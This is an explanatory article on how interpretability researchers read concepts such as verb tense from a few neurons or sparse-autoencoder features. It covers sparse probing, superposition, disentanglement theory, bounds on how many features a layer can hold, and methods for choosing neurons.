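# Why low-dimensional concept recovery matters for interpreting neural network representations

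## What it means to recover a concept from a few dimensions

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a long list of numbers. Probing is a standard way to find out what information those numbers contain. A researcher collects inputs with a known property, such as sentences in the past tense, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from the numbers at one layer. In low-dimensional concept recovery, the probe may use only a few of the layer's hundreds or thousands of numbers, perhaps ten or even one, and the researcher measures how much accuracy remains.

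*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, traces the question underlying this method to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors discussed how a network can spread one concept over many units. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued many properties that probes could read from language models, and in 2019 Dalvi and colleagues began using a probe's weights to pick out individual neurons. By mid-2024, a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, was extracting candidate concepts from models with billions of parameters. The survey still urges care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

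### Activation vectors, neurons and probes

A concept is a property of the input that people can name and label. Past tense is a convenient example because its labels are easy to produce. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated hundreds of thousands of sentences from a grammar that supplies the labels automatically. A sentence in which a dragon damaged some land is labeled past, and one in which a scientist celebrates some findings is labeled present.

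A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation vector h = (h₁, …, h_d) for each token at each layer. In the multilingual version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, d is 768. Each coordinate of the vector, in the network's own basis, is called a neuron. Some researchers, including Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), use the word only for coordinates that come directly after a nonlinearity, which is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately.

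A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and answers "past" when the total is above zero:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A full probe can use every neuron, while a k-sparse probe is the same kind of classifier with nonzero weights on at most k of them. With 768 neurons and k = 2, there are 294,528 possible pairs, so choosing the neurons is a problem in itself. The researcher chooses them, retrains the probe on those neurons alone, and then repeats the process with a larger k. The saturation point is the k beyond which extra neurons hardly improve the probe.

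*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) plotted English verbs against the two most informative of BERT's 768 coordinates, or neurons, and the past and present forms largely fell into separate clouds. The probe fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cloud, so its boundary can curve, but it still tests whether a few neurons are enough to recover a concept. The paper distinguishes extrinsic probing, which tests whether a property is present in a representation at all, from intrinsic probing, which examines how the representation lays it out and includes counting the neurons involved.

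A good score in extrinsic probing may reflect the probe more than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on the language model ELMo. They compared the real task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech with a fake task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned those labels, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them word by word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the fake one, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Accuracy on the real task alone would not have shown how much better the first probe was at memorising labels.

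### Units that respond to more than one thing

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In the simplest possible network, a neuron would instead represent a single concept, such as past tense. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrates the effect in networks small enough to draw. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions in a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because activating one looks like weakly activating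 its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the interference does little harm. Wide layers also have room for many more features than dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d, even though only d directions can be exactly perpendicular.

Polysemantic neurons and superposition often occur together, but neither determines where a given concept is represented. Gurnee and colleagues describe an imaginary layer of 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer is in superposition and all its neurons are polysemantic, yet each feature is represented by a single neuron. A network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition, when it has as many dimensions as features but the features lie at an angle to its axes. Inspecting one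 neuron can show that it is polysemantic, but establishing superposition requires finding more features than neurons.

If the neurons are the wrong axes, one response is to look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. In its simplest form it computes a code

f = ReLU(W h + c)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and f is usually much longer than h, and then rebuilds h from f. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the entries in f, which pushes most entries to zero on any given input. Each entry is an SAE feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model this way. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, learned a dictionary of 32,000 for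 the image model DINOv2, and they state the assumption behind the method openly: every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary much larger than d, and the directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

Researchers hope that one entry of f will stand for past tense. A representation is disentangled if its units match the underlying concepts one to one, up to order and scale. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fail to achieve this because of feature splitting, which spreads one concept over several features. "Unit" here means either a neuron or an SAE feature, and a k-sparse probe works the same way on both.

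### Three meanings of "few dimensions"

People who call a concept low-dimensional may be counting any of three things.

Recovering a concept from a few dimensions may mean reading it from a few coordinates in a fixed basis. Past tense is low-dimensional in this sense if a probe can detect it using two of 768 neurons, and a k-sparse probe measures how many neurons are needed. The count depends on the axes, so rotating the same vectors can change it from two to one, or to 768.

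Researchers who say they can recover a concept from a few dimensions may be counting the dimensions of a linear subspace, which is the number of independent directions the concept needs when those directions can point anywhere. Work on removing concepts from networks usually uses this meaning. For example, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that all the information about a concept lies within some subspace of the activation space. Rotating the space doesn't change the number of dimensions, and even a one-dimensional subspace can involve every neuron in the layer.

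"A few dimensions" may also refer to the intrinsic dimension of a curved set, the number of independent ways a point can move without leaving the set. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, an essay on the same confusion in neuroscience, uses a paper crane to distinguish this from the number of linear dimensions needed to contain the set. The sheet has two intrinsic dimensions, but the folded crane takes up three. His real example comes from recordings of hundreds of grid cells, neurons that track a rat's position. Their activity mostly stayed within about six linear dimensions, and within those six it lay on the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. Perich accepts all of these as valid answers to how many dimensions the cells use. None of them gives the count that a k-sparse probe supplies, which is how few of the recorded cells would have been enough.

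Some concepts in language models appear to lie on curves, which linear probes are poorly suited to capture. For a yes/no concept such as tense, readers may confuse coordinates with directions.

### Why a yes/no concept always comes out as one direction

A linear probe has a single weight vector w, and its output depends only on the component of the activation vector h along w. Two activation vectors with the same component along w get the same answer, however else they differ. This is true however many neurons the layer has, and whether the network encodes tense in one place or spreads it out. Any linear probe trained to detect tense therefore yields a "tense direction", and finding one is informative about the network only to the extent that the probe is accurate.

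*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activation vectors. Past and present tense have two averages, and so one difference between them. It follows, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out, that if removing a single direction by projection erases everything a linear probe could read about a yes/no concept, that direction must be the difference between the two averages. A more flexible classifier may still find traces of tense afterwards, but for linear probes, every yes/no concept they can read has a one-dimensional subspace in every network.

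Counting dimensions becomes informative under any of three conditions.

A concept may have more than two values. Mueller and colleagues also labelled their sentences for sentiment (negative, neutral, positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy, other). A concept with m values has m averages, whose differences span at most m − 1 dimensions, which is two for sentiment and three for domain. They can span fewer. For example, if the neutral average lies on the line between the negative and positive ones, sentiment needs only one dimension. The number of dimensions here depends on the network, so measuring it gives information about the network. Splitting sentiment into separate yes/no questions, as Mueller and colleagues do for their probes, makes each question one-dimensional again.

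The basis may be fixed in advance. It then makes sense to ask whether the tense direction runs along an axis or between many.

Or someone may intervene by changing a unit or a direction and observing what else changes. A small example illustrates the last two conditions.

### Two neurons, one concept

Let z stand for tense, positive for past and negative for present. Let n be a nuisance, a property of the sentence that has nothing to do with tense, such as whether it comes from a fantasy story. Suppose that z and n are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, and that the layer has two neurons:

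h₁ = (z + n)/√2
h₂ = (z − n)/√2

Each neuron has the same variance as z, and its covariance with z is that variance divided by √2. Each neuron's correlation with tense is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71. Together, the two neurons recover tense exactly, because the nuisance cancels when they are added, giving (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = z.

Let z and n each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then h₁ is √2 when both are positive, −√2 when both are negative, and 0 in the other half of cases, where it carries no information about the tense. The best probe is therefore right 75% of the time using h₁ alone and 100% of the time using both neurons.

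Now describe the same layer with axes turned by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = z
u₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = n

After the rotation, one unit is enough to recover tense. The rotation neither adds nor removes information, so a full probe scores 100% in both bases, and in general a full probe's accuracy is the same in any two bases related by a rotation. A 1-sparse probe scores 75% in the original basis and 100% in the rotated one. Tense is one-dimensional in both, but the rotation reduces the number of coordinates needed to specify its direction from two to one. Both original neurons are polysemantic even though there is no superposition, since there are only two features in two dimensions.

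The gap can be much wider. If the nuisance varies three times as much as tense does, each neuron's correlation with tense drops to about 0.32, while the pair still recovers tense exactly. A wider layer has a similar effect. If a layer of d neurons holds d independent features of equal variance, rotated so that tense spreads evenly over all the neurons, the best linear combination of any k neurons correlates with tense at √(k/d). With 768 neurons, the correlation is 0.04 for one neuron and 0.11 for ten, and a probe would need more than 620 neurons to reach 0.9. Real activations are nowhere near this uniform, so these figures are only a guide. Still, they suggest why a probe that saturates at ten units deserves attention, since a concept at a random angle to the axes would usually need far more.

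Intervening on the layer also distinguishes the two bases. Suppose a researcher assumes h₁ is the tense neuron, because it correlates with tense at 0.71, and raises it by some amount. The layer's values for z and n both rise by that amount divided by √2, so the sentence moves equally towards the past and towards fantasy. Raising u₁ changes tense without changing n.

### Which axes mean something

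A count of neurons is therefore only as meaningful as the axes those neurons define, and only some parts of a network give us reason to expect that the axes matter.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why some representations have no privileged basis. If you apply any invertible linear map M to a list of word vectors, and apply M⁻¹ before the weights that read them, the network computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate has a different meaning. There is therefore no more reason to interpret the third coordinate of such a representation than any other direction.

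When a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, rotating the axes before it and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the vector becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns (1, −1). ReLU therefore treats the axes differently from the directions between them. Features that share a neuron also share its nonlinearity and can interfere with each other there, which gives training some incentive to align features with neurons. This incentive doesn't guarantee alignment, and superposition works against it. Because the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special, Gurnee and colleagues define "neuron" narrowly and probe only activations that have just passed through a nonlinearity. SAE features also have privileged axes, since both the ReLU and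 the penalty on the code treat each entry separately.

The residual stream is the main example of a representation whose axes need not have any special role. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it is the running total to which every layer adds its output and from which every layer reads. Layers read and write through linear maps, so one could in principle rotate the whole stream and adjust those maps to compensate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* with a 200-million-parameter model, after simplifying its normalisation step to treat all axes alike. The rotation barely changed the model's loss.

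The same model nevertheless had a privileged basis, meaning that its coordinate axes played a special role. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates took extreme values at some point in the test text, which would be very unlikely if features pointed in random directions. The experiments ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and showed that rounding error was an unlikely one. The suspected cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the extreme coordinates in a 12-million-parameter model and found no privileged basis when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

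A residual-stream coordinate need not mean anything, though one sometimes stands out as a by-product of training. The two BERT coordinates that separate past from present are the best two of 768 in the output of the final layer, where the architecture gives no strong reason for tense to follow the axes. Together they carry a good deal of information about tense, but the scatter plot cannot show whether BERT uses them as units in any sense.

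### Why researchers prefer few dimensions

Researchers have four main reasons for keeping k small.

- People can inspect a few units. Nobody can look through the inputs that activate each of 768 neurons and keep the whole picture in mind, but with two or five it is an afternoon's work.
- A small probe has less room to learn the task by itself. When Hewitt and Liang restricted their linear probe to a weight matrix of rank 10, its accuracy on parts of speech slipped only from 97.2% to 97.0%, while its accuracy on the random labels fell from 71.2% to 64.0%. (Their limit was on directions; a limit on the number of units cuts capacity in a similar way.)
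- Small k tells apart representations that a full probe scores alike, as in the two-neuron example. Mueller and colleagues use it to compare SAE features with residual-stream neurons, on the expectation that a representation trained to be sparse should saturate sooner.
- A few units give an intervention a definite target. Researchers who steer a model, changing a unit during a forward pass to see how the output changes, commonly pick a single SAE feature, which assumes that one unit is enough both to represent the concept and to control it.

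## Theory: when a concept should be readable from few dimensions

A result about disentanglement partly justifies researchers' expectation that a good representation needs few units per concept. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) asked when restricting a predictor to a few units helps, and when it reveals something about the units themselves.

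Their setting is idealised. Each input x has m true factors, such as the position or colour of an object, which form a vector f(x). A network has learned m units of its own, g(x), and an invertible matrix L connects the two:

g(x) = L f(x)

The representation is disentangled if L only reorders and rescales the factors, and linearly entangled if L mixes them. Neither f nor L is known in practice, but the assumption has some support. Lachapelle and colleagues cite Roeder and co-authors, who showed that several common training methods, including next-word prediction, determine a representation only up to a matrix like L.

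### Why a full probe gives the same answer in every basis

Proposition 2.2 of the paper states that a full probe makes identical predictions whether it takes f or g as input, if it is fitted by maximum likelihood with no penalty on the size of the weights. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

The proof starts from the fact that a probe with weights V on the network's units computes V g(x), which equals (V L) f(x), so it is the same function as a probe with weights V L on the true factors. Because L is invertible, V L can be any weight matrix, so the two probes can represent the same set of functions. Given the same data, they learn the same function, as long as there is a single best one. This holds for any finite dataset, so the two probes agree on the test set as well as in training.

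Full-probe accuracy therefore does not indicate whether a layer is disentangled. In the two-neuron example, the full probe scored 100% in both bases, and Proposition 2.2 extends this invariance from rotations to every invertible linear map.

Whether a rotation changes a probe's predictions depends on the penalty, though. Many practical probes use ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. A rotation leaves that sum unchanged, so a ridge probe gives the same predictions in any rotated basis. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which does depend on the axes. To read tense in the two-neuron example, the probe needs weights (1, 0) in the rotated basis and (0.71, 0.71) in the original one. The squared weights add up to 1 in both bases, but the absolute weights add up to 1 in the rotated basis and 1.41 in the original one.

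### What happens to a sparse predictor when units mix

Now suppose that the label depends on only ℓ of the m factors, so that the true weight matrix W has ℓ nonzero columns. Proposition 2.4 gives the best full probe on g when data are unlimited. Its weights are

W L⁻¹

since (W L⁻¹)(L f) = W f. If L only permutes and rescales, then so does L⁻¹. The nonzero weights move to other positions and change size, but there are still ℓ of them. If L mixes factors, a weight that was zero may become nonzero, and the probe may need many more than ℓ units.

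In the two-neuron example, the factors are tense z and the nuisance n, and the task is to read z, so W = (1, 0). The layer's mixing matrix is

L = (1/√2) [1 1; 1 −1]

which is its own inverse. This gives W L⁻¹ = (0.71, 0.71), with weight on both neurons. Suppose the layer had stored 3n in its first neuron and −2z in its second. The ideal weights would then be (0, −½), and one neuron would be enough, even though the layer has the factors in the wrong order, at the wrong scale and with one sign flipped.

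Limiting a probe to ℓ units reduces overfitting in any representation, because the probe can learn fewer functions. The limit doesn't reduce the accuracy the probe can reach in a disentangled representation, where the ideal probe already uses ℓ units. But in an entangled representation it may rule out the ideal probe, and the resulting loss of accuracy may outweigh the reduction in overfitting.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with simulated regression problems. They fitted lasso and ridge regressions to fixed representations that were either disentangled or linearly entangled. When 5% of the factors mattered to the task and there were very few training examples, the lasso on the disentangled representation predicted new data best. This advantage required a disentangled representation, a sparsity penalty and a sparse task. With more examples, all four combinations performed about equally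 well. A researcher with plenty of labels therefore can't rely on predictive accuracy to detect an entangled layer, and has to limit the number of units directly.

### When sparse probes do imply disentangled units

The argument so far goes from disentanglement to sparse probes. Interpretability researchers would like to infer the reverse, that if a probe works with few units, those units match the underlying factors. Theorem 3.1 of the same paper justifies this inference under strong conditions.

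The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks that share one representation. Each task depends on its own subset of the factors, with its own weights. The representation is optimized so that the predictors fit every task as well as possible, while each predictor uses no more units than the number of factors its task depends on. Any representation that solves this optimization problem is disentangled.

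The proof counts how often the predictors use each unit. Because L is invertible, we can pair each factor with a different unit that is needed to reconstruct it. Every task that uses a factor must then use the paired unit, so the predictors already use as many units as they are allowed. Suppose one of these units also helps to reconstruct a second factor. Some task uses the second factor without the first, and its predictor would have to use that unit too, so the total would exceed the limit. Therefore, no unit can help reconstruct more than one factor.

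Two of the conditions do most of the work:

- For any factor, the tasks that do not use it must between them cover all the other factors. Otherwise the "some task" in the proof may not exist.
- Among tasks that use the same factors, the weights must vary enough that no fixed mixture keeps recurring. If every task used tense and the nuisance only as the sum z + n, the neuron h₁ would solve all of them alone, and the entangled layer would look sparser than the true factors.

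The theorem also requires the factors to vary enough across inputs, but does not require them to be statistically independent. This is unusual among results of this type, and it is useful because properties of real text are often correlated.

To test the idea, Lachapelle and colleagues used 3D Shapes, a dataset of synthetic images with known factors. They created tasks by drawing sparse random weights, then trained one network with a lasso penalty on its predictors and another with a ridge penalty. Except at very large penalties, both learned representations that were linearly equivalent to the true factors, so full probes would have performed about equally well on either. At some penalty strengths, the lasso network's units matched individual factors as well as or better than those of the alternatives, and strong correlations between the factors weakened the match only slightly. Choosing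 the penalty strength without knowing the factors remained a problem, because an entangled representation can be just as accurate on held-out data as a disentangled one.

### Why one sparse probe is not enough

Consider another layer with two neurons:

u₁ = z
u₂ = z + n

A probe on u₁ alone predicts tense perfectly, but the layer is still entangled because u₂ mixes tense with the nuisance variable n. A researcher would detect this only by probing for n, which equals u₂ − u₁ and so requires both neurons.

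If a researcher could list all m factors and read each one perfectly from a single unit, each factor would have its own unit, because two independent factors cannot both be multiples of the same unit. But nobody has a complete list of the factors for a language model, and a probe for tense tests only one of them.

The theorem also assumes that the number of factors is known and equals the number of units. Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, found that sparsity alone did not produce high disentanglement when the number of factors was unknown. One reason is that a sparsity penalty does not prevent duplicates. If two units both encode tense, each task can use either one and remain equally sparse. To address this, they add a second penalty that encourages different tasks to reuse the same units.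 They prove a companion result for independent factors, but expect real data to violate its assumptions. They suggest that for such data, the idea of one true set of factors "may even be ill-posed".

A low saturation point is therefore what disentanglement predicts for a concept that depends on few factors. Other arrangements predict it too.

### Why superposition spreads concepts over neurons

In superposition, features outnumber neurons, so no invertible L exists and neither of Lachapelle's propositions applies directly. The theory needs a different starting point.

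Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to make features less aligned with individual neurons, even where a nonlinearity favours alignment. One reason is that a layer of d neurons has only d axes, so it can give at most d features a neuron each, or 2d if a neuron's positive and negative values represent different features. Any further feature must either combine several neurons or point in the same direction as an existing feature. If two features share a direction, the layer's activations alone can't distinguish them. The imaginary layer that stores Python code and romance novels on the same neurons has this problem.

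In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, nothing favours aligning features with individual neurons in the compressed layer. The network compresses a list of features x into h = W x and rebuilds it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where column W_i of W is the direction of feature i. Because Wᵀh = WᵀW x, the output depends on W only through the inner products W_i · W_j, which don't change when the compressed layer is rotated. The training objective therefore determines the angles between features but not their angles to the neurons, which depend on the random starting point and the optimiser. A direction at a random angle usually involves nearly every neuron.

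A concept may lack a neuron of its own for reasons other than superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes work by Lecomte and co-authors on networks wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Random initial weights can still place several features on the same neuron, and a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep them there.

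### A fraction of a dimension is not a number of neurons

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how much of the layer's space a feature has to itself. The dimensionality of feature i is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator projects every feature, including i itself, onto the direction of i, and so measures how many features share that direction.

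A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1/1 = 1, a dedicated dimension. In an antipodal pair, two features of unit length point in opposite directions, so each has D = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have overlaps of −½, so each has D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Each of the five features in a pentagon has D = ⅖. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the measured values clustered at fractions like these. They thought there was a good chance that this regular geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

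It is tempting to read D_i as an estimate of how many units a probe needs, but the two quantities measure different things. D_i depends only on lengths and angles between features, so rotating the layer doesn't change it. The saturation point of a k-sparse probe depends on the angle between the feature and the neurons. Either can change while the other stays fixed, as four ways to use two neurons show:

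| Arrangement in a layer of two neurons | D for each feature | Neurons at which a probe saturates |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, one on each axis | 1 | 1 |
| The same two features, turned 45 degrees | 1 | 2 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one on each axis | ½ | 1 |
| The same two pairs, turned 45 degrees | ½ | 2 |

As Shi and colleagues point out, the D values sum to at most the number of dimensions in the layer, but these values don't determine a decoder or its accuracy.

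Recovery can saturate at one neuron and still be imperfect. Shi and colleagues work through an antipodal pair on a single neuron, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently present (1) or absent (0). If each is present 5% of the time, a ReLU decoder recovers about 95% of the variance in either feature. The best linear decoder recovers only 50%, however rare the features are. But a classifier that predicts f₁ is present whenever h exceeds ½ errs only when both features are present, which happens on 0.25% of inputs. So a poor linear fit to a feature's value doesn't show that the feature is missing from the layer, since a yes/no probe may still detect it almost perfectly.

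### How many features a layer can hold

Toy networks show that superposition can happen, but they don't establish how far it can go. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives limits by separating two assumptions that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that each feature's value is also a weighted sum of neuron activations, to within a tolerance ε.

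Let M be the number of features and s the largest number active on any one input. The required number of neurons d depends on the decoder:

- With a suitable nonlinear decoder, d of order s log(M/s) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.
- With linear probes, d of order s² log M is enough, and d must be at least of order (s²/log s) log(M/s).

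When k features are active, linear reading therefore needs roughly k² dimensions, while nonlinear reading needs little more than k. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear probe does not remove this gap for features that are either present or absent. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has this form, so the same limit applies to it.

The factor s² arises because interference from active features adds up. If a probe responds to each of s active features with an error of up to ε/s, the total error is at most ε. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d must be of order s²/ε², with an extra factor of log M to keep the overlap small for every pair among the M features. The lower bound is harder to prove, because the probe for a feature need not point in the same direction as the feature itself. Garg and colleagues show that when d is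 too small, at least one probe must respond noticeably to 2s other features. At least half of those responses have the same sign, so they add up.

The number of features grows exponentially with the number of neurons, d. With s = 10 and ε = 0.5, according to the formula in the proof, about 22,700 neurons are enough for a million features and about 44,800 are enough for a trillion. Doubling s to 20 raises the figure for a million features to about 90,600.

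These bounds apply to the number of neurons in the whole layer, and a single probe may need far fewer or all of them. In the construction behind the upper bound, every feature direction has entries of +1/√d or −1/√d, so every feature involves every neuron equally. A probe that uses the whole layer therefore works well, but a small one works badly. For a rough calculation, suppose that a feature is either present or absent while ten others are active at the same strength. If a probe averages ten neurons, with signs matched to the feature, the interference has a standard deviation as large as the signal, and the probe errs about 31% of the time. With 100 neurons the error rate is about 6%, and with 1,000 it is less than one in a million. Choosing the neurons carefully would hardly help, because each carries the feature equally strongly.

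A few neurons can be enough to read a concept in such a layer if its signal is much stronger than the interference, so a low saturation point does not by itself rule out random spreading.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish a feature's representation vector, the direction in which activations move when the feature changes, from its probe vector, the weights that read it. Accurate reading requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features. A feature's own two vectors need not be parallel, and Garg and colleagues construct layers in which they are almost perpendicular. In the layer with u₁ = z and u₂ = z + n, the probe vector for tense is (1, 0), but its representation vector is (1, 1) because a change in tense moves both neurons. A probe can therefore read a concept from one neuron even when the network represents it across several.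 The two vectors for each feature must nearly coincide if every representation and probe vector has length one and the reading error is close to zero, but trained networks need not satisfy that condition.

### Whether there is a right set of features to find

A concept spread over thousands of neurons may still correspond to one SAE feature, provided that the right directions exist and the autoencoder finds them. Their existence was in doubt because sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points had been found to learn different features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) sets out conditions under which the right directions exist and tests some of the consequences.

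The theory assumes that every activation vector is exactly A z(x), where the columns of A are M "atomic" directions and z(x) gives the strength of each atom in the input. Strengths are never negative, and at most K atoms are active at once. The theory also assumes that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. Under these assumptions, z(x) can be recovered from the activation vector even though M is much larger than the activation dimension d.

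This description is essentially unique (Theorem 1). Any other well-behaved dictionary that describes every activation exactly, with the same M and K, has the same entries in a different order. No exact dictionary can use fewer than K active entries per input, and one with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins a single word for both. To describe a tree alone, that person needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so the combined word saves nothing.

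The theorem assumes that every possible set of K atoms occurs together in some input, at sufficiently varied strengths. This is a strong assumption for real text, and it fails whenever one atom implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the atomic directions are then no longer strictly unique.

Their second result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold all the atoms, as any real sparse autoencoder may be. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary with m entries whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom for which

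p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that one dictionary entry points in nearly the same direction as the atom, and that a threshold on one entry predicts when the atom is active. For a common enough atom, then, the theory predicts that a 1-sparse probe on SAE features should work.

If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the theorem guarantees recovery of only on the order of √m atoms, a shrinking share of the dictionary, although simulations recovered far more. It also assumes that no atom always appears with another and that the dictionary has the correct K. A third theorem relaxes the first assumption for families in which a parent atom is active whenever one of its children is. In large enough dictionaries, single features should then track both the parent and the children. The proof assistant Lean has checked the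 theoretical results.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn a text into a single vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from 90 million texts. They counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

In the autoencoders of size 4,096, 72.6% of features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger autoencoder. Matching features by when they activate, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For comparison, Peng and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on the same datasets. Its directions matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the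 datasets is unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

The theory predicted these substantial agreements. They show that many features are stable, but not that they are atoms. Nobody knows the true atoms of either model, and a tendency common to all sparse autoencoders could also produce matching features. About 30% of the features in the size-4,096 autoencoders did not persist. The tests also leave out the internal layers of language models, where most probing takes place. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next step.

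The theory also makes the more unusual prediction that feature splitting can reverse as a dictionary grows. If a small dictionary has one feature for a broad concept, a medium one may replace it with several narrow features, each mixing the broad concept with one special case. A large enough dictionary should then recover the broad concept as a single feature. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in the Gemini autoencoders for the prefix "a". With 512 features, one feature responded to between 88% and 100% of the test cases beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the closest equivalent still responded to every "ah" case but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as". With 131,072 features, a single feature again responded to at least 93% of each group. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active features per input as the largest ones,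 so splitting may result more from too strict a limit on active features than from the size of the dictionary.

The number of SAE features a k-sparse probe needs for a concept therefore depends on how the autoencoder was trained. For the same embedding model, a probe for the prefix "a" could need one feature from the smallest autoencoder, several from an intermediate one, and one again from the largest.

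## How the few units are chosen and how the choice can mislead

A layer of 768 neurons contains about 2 × 10²² different sets of ten. To be sure of finding the ten that best reveal tense, a researcher might have to train a probe on every set. The problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any fast method to solve it in every case. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, and a shortcut that misses good neurons makes a concept look spread across more neurons than it is.

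### Five selection methods

The quickest shortcut is to score each neuron by its mean difference. The researcher averages each neuron's activation over the past-tense examples, subtracts its average over the present-tense examples, and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences in either direction. The researcher then trains a probe on those k neurons alone.

To choose neurons with L1-regularised logistic regression, the researcher first trains a linear probe on all of them. The probe outputs a probability, and the L1 penalty, which the lasso also uses, pushes many of its weights to zero. The researcher then keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute weights and retrains on those. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that such rankings are fragile, because the weights also depend on the neurons' variance, the strength of the penalty and the overlap between neurons. If two neurons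 carry the same signal, one of them may receive all the weight.

Their own method is greedy, starting with the best neuron and repeatedly adding whichever one helps most. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way would mean training about 38,400 probes for one concept. They avoid this by fitting their probe's bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions for past and present tense to all 768 neurons at once. Each distribution has a list of averages and a table of covariances, and deleting the entries for some neurons leaves exactly the distribution for the rest. They can therefore score any subset without further training, using the probability that the probe, given only those neurons, assigns to the correct labels of held-out examples.

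In adaptive thresholding, Gurnee and colleagues instead start with many neurons. They train a probe on them, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and retrain the probe so the remaining weights can adjust. They then repeat the process, in one set of experiments going from 256 neurons down to one.

Gurnee and colleagues also introduced optimal sparse probing, which chooses the neurons and their weights together by solving a single optimisation problem. The solver keeps a lower limit on the loss that any set of k neurons could achieve, and tightens it with each set it tries. Once the loss of the best set so far reaches that limit, no other set can do better. This guarantee is practical only for small k, and even then it covered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, because they searched no others. They also stopped the solver after 60 seconds, and at larger k it often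 ran for the full time. The guarantee applies to the loss on the training examples, so another set may do better on new ones.

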